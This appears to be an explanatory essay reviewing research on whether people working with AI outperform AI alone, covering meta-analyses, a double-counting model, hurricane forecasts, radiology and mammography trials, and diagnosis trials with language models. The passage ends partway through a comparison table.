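In more than 95% of the systems, the machine gave advice and the person made the final decision, so the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about other arrangements. It cannot show that process matters less than model strength, because the experiments varied the machine's strength far more than they varied the process.

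In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how each experiment in the same 74 papers worked. In 236 of the 370 results, participants saw the machine's output while deciding. In 114, they first answered alone and could then revise. In nearly all the rest, they had to ask for advice or wait for it. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and 332 of the results came from single-session experiments, so participants had little time to develop a way of working with the machine.

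The systems were also old by current standards, since the search ended in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. In 65 results, the researchers simulated the AI. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023, but the 2023 average was not clearly different from zero, and the mix of tasks may have changed between those years.

Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so that the person and the machine did different parts of it:

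- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and told it which features mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. The combination was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI and 75% for the therapists.
- An AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. The combination scored 84%, the AI 75% and people 67%.
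- An AI wrote summaries of online posts and people edited them. These summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own at 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people got by writing from scratch.

The first two processes gave each partner work it did well. In the third, people started from a draft worse than what they would have written themselves. The average synergy across the three experiments was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps in general.

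A formula can also combine the answers, as in the experiment with neuroscience abstracts. According to Berger and colleagues, synergy is well documented when people and machines judge independently and a statistical rule merges their judgements. The poor average in the meta-analysis comes from experiments in which a person had to merge them.

### Learning when to trust the machine

Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn in which cases the machine tends to be wrong. In a revised version of the 2025 re-analysis on human learning, Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 papers told participants the correct answers during the main task. Those 10 papers supplied 98 of the 370 results. The median experiment had 30 cases per participant.

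Average synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak. The difference was larger in experiments that also explained the AI's answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This could be why explanations seemed useless in the original meta-analysis. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing, but people who find out which answers were wrong can work out which explanations to distrust.

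But the positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and not others, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

In three experiments with data on individual cases, participants gradually learned to side with a machine that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. This makes the combination less bad, but someone who learns to follow the machine every time only matches its score.

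### Newer experiments with generative AI

Better machines have not removed the deficit. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the 2024 one. Average augmentation was 0.53. Average synergy, calculated from the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outliers. The interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that combinations have become better or worse.

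This time there was also a sign that process matters, as experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task tended to have higher synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this meta-analysis. When an agent built on another company's model rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

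Most advice experiments leave out follow-up questions, which people using language models ask all the time. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

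Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, even though the model was stronger than the people. The 2024 meta-analysis found losses in that situation. Participants improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers.

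The researchers then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations from an AI but could not reply to it. The advice helped only when the AI was right, and on every question it got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Overall, people with advice achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

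This fits the idea that a better way of consulting the machine can produce synergy, but it doesn't isolate that effect. The two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, as well as in whether people could reply. A conversation also gives the model several attempts at a question, which may explain some of the gain. A fairer comparison would let the model reconsider its answers when working alone too.

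Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. The correlation between the two was 0.64 in the group whose solo ability they could measure best, so the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the model knew benefited more from it, but they were no better at the questions when alone. In freestyle chess, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch had found no correspondence between the two skills. Some of what looks like a good process may therefore be a personal skill, as it may have been for the amateurs of 2005.

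### Why synergy may exist only for a time

A person working with a much stronger machine can do worse than the machine alone, even though they could match it by following its advice. Amin and colleagues show that correlation neglect, which means double-counting shared evidence, can cause this.

In a medical example from their paper, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it on unrelated evidence, the probability is 83.1%. But if they rely on exactly the same evidence and always flag the same patients, the probability is still 6.5% after both flags. A doctor who assumed that the flags were independent would believe it was 83.1%.

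In the main model, the person and the machine each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, some of which they share. The overlap parameter, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the machine's clues are new to the person, to 1, when none are. Error overlap is a different measure, which counts wrong answers instead of shared clues.

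Each source has a precision, which rises with the number of clues behind it. Let *p* be the precision of what is known beforehand, *h* that of the person's clues and *m* that of the machine's, and let T = *p* + *h* + *m*. The person gives each source the weight its precision deserves but does not notice that some clues are in both. The average squared errors are then:

person alone = 1 / (*p* + *h*)

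machine alone = 1 / (*p* + *m*)

person using the machine = 1 / T + 2λ*m* / T²

The term 1 / T would be the error if the two sources shared no clues. The other term is the extra error caused by overlap, which leaves the machine with less to add and leads the person to count the shared clues twice.

In one of the paper's examples, *p* and *h* are both 1 and λ is 0.67, so the person already has two-thirds of the machine's clues. The formulas give these errors for three machines of increasing strength, where lower is better:

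| Machine's precision (*m*) | Person alone | Machine alone | Person using the machine | Person using it perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The weakest machine makes the person slightly worse, because its few new clues do not make up for the double-counting. The machine that equals the person produces synergy. The strongest machine still helps the person, but the machine alone does better than the two together. In this example, synergy exists only when *m* is between 0.68 and 1.10.

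The upper limit exists because a stronger machine has more of what the person knows. At *m* = 1.3, it already has 87% of the person's clues, so the person has little left to add but still distorts the result by double-counting. A perfect user would still do better than the machine, with an error of 0.427 against 0.435. The person's way of combining the evidence therefore rules out synergy at this point, and a better process could bring it back. Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate new information from what the user already knows, and machines trained to predict what people miss. But the possible gain is small and shrinks as the machine takes in more of the person's clues.

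The limits also depend on the overlap. If λ is below 0.5, even a very weak machine helps, and only the upper limit remains. With *p* and *h* equal to 1, no machine produces synergy once λ is above 0.75. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field, because better machines usually draw more clues from the same accessible pool. If so, progress in AI moves each field towards the point where the machine works better alone than with a person, unless people learn to combine evidence better or find clues that the machine cannot get.

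The experiments fit the upper limit better than the lower one. Synergy was negative on average when the AI was stronger, as the model predicts for machines well above the person's level. But when the person was stronger, average synergy was clearly positive, so weak machines did not generally do harm. Perhaps overlap was low in most of those tasks, but researchers have not yet measured λ in real work. The model also allows only one estimate from the machine and one kind of error by the person, so it does not cover conversations or people who trust themselves too much.

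### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting allows a comparison outside the laboratory, with experienced professionals and outcomes that are known within days. The US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts of where each storm will go (its track) and how strong its winds will be. Its forecasters consult several computer models, and *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that they began to include an AI model from Google DeepMind in 2025. Because the forecasters could see that model's forecast, comparing it with the official one shows whether they improved on it.

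In the 2026 season up to early September, the DeepMind model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Lowry used verification data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. The model's advantage reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and this was the second season in a row in which it had beaten the official track forecasts. The model and the official forecasts were about equally good at predicting storm strength.

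The results on strength are less informative than they look because the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, Isaias, did not form until October, so the Atlantic part of the comparison included only weaker storms. DeepMind's forecast of Isaias was impressive, though it was only one storm. Conventional models at first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin.

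The track results show negative synergy in a setting that should favour people, since forecasters are experts, see several models, and find out after every storm which forecasts were right. Feedback alone was evidently not enough to prevent it, although two seasons may be too short to learn when a new model fails. The forecasters may also have had good reasons to depart from the model. The public may stop trusting an official forecast that swings back and forth every few hours, so a forecaster might move towards a new track gradually and accept a larger average error.

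The scores also do not show how much the model helped the forecasters, because nobody recorded what they would have predicted without it. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) credits the model with up to an extra day of warning. Whether people get that extra day depends partly on how closely the official forecasters follow the model and which stretches of coast they decide to warn. Track error does not measure those warning decisions.

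## Medical scans: dividing cases between radiologists and AI

A hospital can show an AI system's opinion to a radiologist on every scan, as the hurricane forecasters saw DeepMind's forecast for every storm. Or it can use the same system to sort scans, so that some get more human attention than others. A large experiment on chest X-rays tested the first design. Breast-cancer screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have tried designs that include some sorting.

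### Showing the prediction to every radiologist

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists diagnosed past patients from the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, used only the image to estimate the probability of each possible finding.

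Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so each worked under all four conditions. Most saw different patients in each condition, but 68 read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how its prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray. Of these, 33 waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, and the other 35 always gave their unaided opinion first.

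Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the answer key came from five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the panel, and an AI that detected something the panel had missed would score lower for it. The main results held under several other ways of building the key.

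The researchers measured the probability that the AI, or a radiologist, would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a finding than to one without it. The AI's probability was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so combining the two could improve somewhat on the AI alone.

When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, they moved their estimates closer to it, reducing the average gap by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists could therefore use extra information, including some that the AI did not have.

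Lack of effort or trust does not easily explain the result. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and participants spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had its predictions. With the AI, 48% of participants improved and the others got worse.

The effect of the AI's predictions depended on how confident the AI and the radiologist were. Radiologists did better with the predictions when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt the performance of those who were already confident that nothing was there. Someone who combined evidence correctly would not do worse on average after receiving more of it, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions incorrectly.

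### Underweighting and double-counting

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, even though both were based partly on the same X-ray. This is the double-counting that Amin and colleagues analysed in theory.

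The researchers estimated both mistakes with a formula for the radiologist's final belief. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would put a weight of 1 on both terms and count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists behaved as if the full difference between the AI's probability and the finding's usual frequency were new evidence.

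An invented case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% probability, and the AI gives 40%. Suppose also that the AI usually gives higher scores than this to X-rays with a similar shadow. Its 40% should then lower the radiologist's estimate. But a radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent, and gives both full weight, will count the 40% as evidence for the finding because it is twice the usual frequency, and will go from 60% to 80%. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate still rises, to about 65%.

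In this example, the low weight on the AI limits the damage from double-counting. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more without correcting the double-counting would make their final estimate worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would only reduce the AI's benefit, whereas double-counting can make a person's decisions worse than without the AI.

They also sorted the readings by how double-counting should affect them. In 25% of readings, double-counting should still move the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 23%, it should move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, the direction should be right but the change might be too large, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost cancel out, which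 is why the average hardly changed.

The formula fits the radiologists' behaviour better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but it does not show how the radiologists reasoned. They might have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. Better training might help with the second problem. Before the experiment, participants studied 50 X-rays with the AI's output, which taught them what its scores look like but not necessarily when to discount them.

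### Choosing who decides each case

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the cases for one finding, airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. For each AI score, they compared letting the AI decide, letting the radiologist decide alone, and letting the radiologist decide with the AI's prediction. The best division depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to the radiologist's time, which they valued at $10 per patient. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction.

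The division with the lowest cost of errors would also save about $4.90 of radiologist time per case compared with having radiologists read every case unaided. The researchers calculated this from performance they had already measured and did not test the division on new patients. The best division also depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

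Two of the researchers and a new co-author did run such a test, using fact-checking instead of scans. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

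The researchers first measured how often people were right when shown each AI probability. When the AI gives 80%, following it would be right 80% of the time, so the AI should decide if people who see that number do worse. At 50%, following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. Results from 1,501 participants suggested leaving statements to people when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%, and leaving the rest to the AI. The researchers then tested several rules on new participants, each of whom worked under every rule.

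| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

This is close to a clean test of Kasparov's idea, since only the rules changed. People who saw every prediction did worse than the AI alone, while dividing the cases produced synergy of 1.6 percentage points. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others made no clear difference.

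The method also predicted the accuracy of every rule to within 1.6 points. This is useful because a hospital could not test every possible division of cases on patients. But it could use past decisions to measure how accurate its radiologists are at each AI score, provided they saw the score and someone later established the right answer.

Each setting would need its own measurements, since people's mistakes differ between settings. The fact-checkers gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information, whereas earlier work attributed the radiologists' mistakes to too little confidence in the AI. The benefit of dividing cases also depends on the AI model. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model two years newer. The best rule still gave some statements to people, but in this fact-checking task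 it was hardly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

### The Swedish trial

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a process in which an AI system helped decide how many radiologists were needed. It took place within the national programme, at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), one of its earlier reports. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two processes. The AI-supported process worked as follows:

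1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Mammograms with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score. On mammograms that scored 8 or more, they could also see marks where the AI had found something suspicious.
4. The radiologists read the images and decided which women to call back for more tests.

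The rule gives extra attention to the scans with the highest risk, which in screening are also some of the least certain. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1 woman in 100, so even most women with the highest scores did not have cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. These include cancers the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

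| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row can be calculated from the interval cancers and the sensitivity, and it matches the 29% increase in detected cancers given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Specificity was equal, so about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm in each group, or roughly 800 women per group. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, which reduced the average from the usual two readings per mammogram to just over one.

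The university's title also includes the claim "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the evidence for that is weaker. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that they became rarer. It does show that halving the reading for most scans did not make them much more common, because it ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set before the trial for accepting the new process.

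The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the difference may be chance, but many of the extra cancers would probably have come to light only after the two years, or never. Earlier detection can save a life if the cancer is dangerous, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if the cancer is harmless. Encouraging signs in the final results include fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues only describe these differences and do not test them.

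It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the routing, because the AI both decided how many people read each mammogram and showed them its opinion. A single radiologist who sees the AI's marks on the image may find cancers that two unaided radiologists would miss. If so, showing the opinion improved detection and routing mainly saved time. A third group, with the same routing but no visible scores or marks, would have separated the two effects.

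If the marks did help, that would seem to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment, where seeing the AI's opinion brought no average gain. The two studies used different tasks and AI systems, but the kind of advice may also matter. Radiologists can examine a marked spot for themselves, whereas with only a probability they have nothing to check and must decide how much weight to give it. Neither study tested this explanation.

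### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German PRAIM study, which was larger than MASAI and kept two readers for every mammogram. It covered more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites. When its confidence was high, the AI either labelled a mammogram as normal or triggered a "safety net" warning that it was suspicious. It gave no prediction on the rest. The chest X-ray results are a reason to favour this rule, because the AI did harm there mainly when it shared uncertain predictions.

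According to a later review, *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of 463,094 women. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, 17.6% more than in the group without AI support, and called back a slightly smaller share for more tests.

But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Radiologists who used it often may have been more skilled or more careful. They may also have used it for particular kinds of mammogram, so one group could have contained more cancers from the start. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as age or breast density, but not for a radiologist's reasons for opening the AI. Random assignment would have addressed both the differences between radiologists and their selection of mammograms.

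PRAIM adds evidence that AI support can work outside a tightly controlled trial. It included every kind of radiologist at the participating sites and mammography machines from five manufacturers, and the AI received updates during the study. Its results make it more likely that the rise in detection in MASAI was not limited to that trial's four Swedish sites. But detection rates alone can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, which is why MASAI's two years of follow-up are useful.

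### The missing comparison with the machine alone

MASAI can show augmentation but not synergy, because it compared AI-supported reading with two human readers. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so nobody knows how the AI would have done alone on the same women. No randomised trial appears to have compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the AI alone.

Studies of past mammograms come closer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's system, used 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The AI alone detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. It also wrongly flagged 57 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with the radiologist's 48. The women's records covered 39 months, so the total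 included many cancers that appeared long after the scan, and these percentages can't be compared with MASAI's 80.5%.

The evaluation suggests that an AI can find more cancers than one radiologist, but MASAI's radiologists had the AI's help, and the control group had two readers. When the researchers also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. The simulation had to assume how radiologists would settle disagreements with the AI, which is the kind of judgement that went wrong in the chest X-ray experiment.

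*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* comes closest to the missing comparison. It compared one unaided radiologist with the AI alone and with a process that divided the cases between them. The AI cleared the mammograms it was confident were normal, and a radiologist read the rest without seeing the AI's classification. A safety net covered the mammograms the AI was confident were suspicious. The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologist, but the divided process was more accurate than either, so the routing produced synergy here.

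That result has two weaknesses. The study reused decisions radiologists had made in ordinary screening, when they saw every mammogram. If the AI removed most of the normal mammograms, radiologists would see a higher share of cancers and might become more alert, or call back too many women. The study also included only cancers that screening had found and mammograms that follow-up had confirmed as normal. The AI could therefore get no credit for finding a cancer the radiologists had missed, which makes the comparison unfair to the AI working alone.

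Any process that routes scans by an AI's scores also needs someone to check regularly whether those scores have shifted. When researchers ran the system from the Google evaluation alongside live screening at 12 sites, the scores had shifted enough that they needed to reset the thresholds. A hospital that kept the old thresholds would have sent the wrong mammograms to its radiologists, even if the AI could still tell healthy women from those with cancer.

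MASAI's own records could fill part of the gap. The AI scored every mammogram in its group, and the researchers know which women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. They could calculate how many of those cancers the AI alone would have flagged at a given threshold. The AI's false alarms would be harder to count, because women it flagged but the radiologist cleared had no further tests. Some apparent false alarms could be slow-growing cancers that are still undiagnosed.

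## Diagnosis: doctors working with language models

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment received a probability from the AI and could not ask it anything. Doctors who use a language model can describe a patient, ask questions and dispute the answers, and they usually have thousands of possible diagnoses to choose from. There are therefore more ways to organise the work, including more bad ones.

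Most experiments on this use vignettes, which are written cases with the patient's history, examination and test results already collected.

### GPT-4 without a plan for using it

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial, run in late 2023 with 50 US doctors and OpenAI's GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. Half the doctors could use GPT-4's ordinary chat interface as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The rest had only the usual resources. Each doctor had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The vignettes had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

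For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded up to 1 point for each plausible diagnosis, up to 2 for its supporting findings, and up to 2 for its opposing findings. For the final diagnosis, the best answer earned 2 points and a plausible alternative earned 1. Most of the score therefore depended on the written reasoning.

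The median score was 74% for doctors with their usual resources and 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

So the doctors with GPT-4 could have gained about 16 points by submitting its answers unchanged. The trial gave them a strong model but no method for working with it. Each doctor had to decide whether to paste in the whole case, whether to form an opinion first, and what to do when the model disagreed. They may have asked it poor questions or rejected its correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

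GPT-4 "alone" also had some human help, because the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts and always gave it the complete case. Part of the gap may therefore come from better prompting. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, since a model can quickly fill in every part of a form, while a doctor with limited time may leave out findings they have considered. GPT-4's score came from only 18 answers, three for each case.

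### A designed workflow

Some of the same researchers then tried to improve the process. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, first released in 2025) used the same vignettes and scoring with 70 other doctors. The researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions for working with a doctor but did not train it further. Before the doctors began, a team member showed them how to paste in the full case.

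The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. When the AI came second, the process was as follows:

1. The doctor answered all the questions using their usual resources.
2. The doctor pasted the case and their answers into the AI system.
3. The AI gave its own analysis, which was supposed to ignore the doctor's.
4. The AI wrote a synthesis that listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.
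5. The doctor could discuss the case with the AI, then revised or kept their answers.

When the AI came first, the doctor read its analysis before answering, and the synthesis was optional.

Doctors in the AI-second group averaged 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. Doctors in the AI-first group averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the AI-first doctors scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would matter most to a patient. That is a little surprising, because people are often advised to commit to an answer first so that the machine's answer does not sway them.

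One possible reason is that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI came second, compared with 3% when it came first. The AI was instructed to give an independent opinion, but when it came second it had already read the doctor's answers and seems to have repeated some of them, so the doctors got less new information from it.

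A hospital could avoid this by having the model analyse the case in a separate conversation and hiding the result until the doctor has answered, so that the two opinions are independent. Everett and colleagues did not test this version, so their result is not good evidence against asking the doctor to answer first.

Consulting the AI also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared a similar pair of processes, in which doctors used an AI either during their reasoning or after it. Both raised accuracy, but here too some doctors gave up correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong suggestions.

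### Whether the better process closed the gap

In the first trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below the model alone. In the second, the difference was 5 points when the AI came second and 2 points when it came first. Unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials, and the model alone did no better in the second, so a stronger model does not explain the improvement. The new process probably closed most of the gap.

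This is still not a clean test, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to the designed workflow or the ordinary chat interface. The doctors in the second trial also had more experience with AI, with 39% using it at least weekly compared with 16% in the first. We also don't know which change mattered. Making sure the model received the whole case might have produced much of the gain, without any synthesis or discussion.

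The workflow also did not produce synergy, because doctors who used it at best came close to the performance of the AI alone. They may have improved mainly by adopting more of the AI's answers. Kasparov's amateurs, by contrast, supposedly beat strong computers.

### Pooling independent diagnoses

A formula can combine doctors' and models' diagnoses without a doctor having to judge the model's advice. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on vignettes. They took more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses that doctors had already submitted and had five language models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, each produce a ranked list of five diagnoses per case.

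Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then received points from every list that included it:

points = weight of the doctor or model ÷ rank on its list

A first choice counted in full, a second choice half, and so on. The weights depended on accuracy in a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The diagnosis with the most points went to the top of the pooled list.

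The pool of five models did better than 85% of the doctors. Adding doctors to the pool still improved its accuracy, and a doctor paired with any single model was more accurate than either alone.

Combining doctors with models worked because they made different errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single doctor had included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and a pool of five doctors in 55% to 65%. When both were wrong, two models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer than a doctor and a model were.

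Suppose, for example, that a patient has sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. One doctor and two models, all with a weight of 1, each rank it second. If their first choices are tuberculosis, lymphoma and a fungal infection, each of these gets 1 point. Sarcoidosis gets half a point from each reviewer and wins with 1.5 points, although nobody ranked it first. If all three had ranked lymphoma first, lymphoma would have won with 3 points.

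Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer. In diagnosis, wrong answers can scatter across thousands of diseases, while correct answers agree and so add up when combined. Errors on the same cases therefore do less damage here than in the yes-or-no tasks considered earlier, as long as the wrong answers differ.

The gains may be smaller in practice. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, leaving out many of the simple ones that doctors usually see. The gain from adding doctors was also smallest for the best model, and all five models are now old. In the study, the pooled answer counted without any doctor having to accept it. If a hospital showed it to doctors as advice, they could reject it when it was right, as they can with a model's answer.

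Zöller and colleagues suggest limiting second opinions to cases where the first doctor and the AI disagree or the first doctor is unsure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared a similar rule with giving people AI advice and reported that combining independent judgements improved accuracy.

### Trials with stronger models

In the best recent comparison, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Doctors without AI were right 37% of the time, doctors with it 58%, and GPT-5 alone 77%.

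In 178 answers, the doctor was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. As in the knee study, automation bias was a much smaller problem than rejecting good advice. Doctors may have good reason to be cautious with a model whose record they don't know, but in this trial their caution led them to miss many correct diagnoses.

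The AI group's first answers were right 25% of the time, below the 37% for doctors who never saw a suggestion. Doctors in the AI group may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If so, the rise from 25% to 58% overstates the benefit, and comparing their final 58% with the other group's 37% is fairer. The doctors without AI also had no other resources to consult, unlike those in the GPT-4 trials.

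*RareLens* (2026), a study of a system for rare diseases, found the same pattern. It counted a case as a success only if every stage was handled correctly.

| Study | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, ordinary chat | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | GPT-4, designed workflow | 75% | 82% | 87% |
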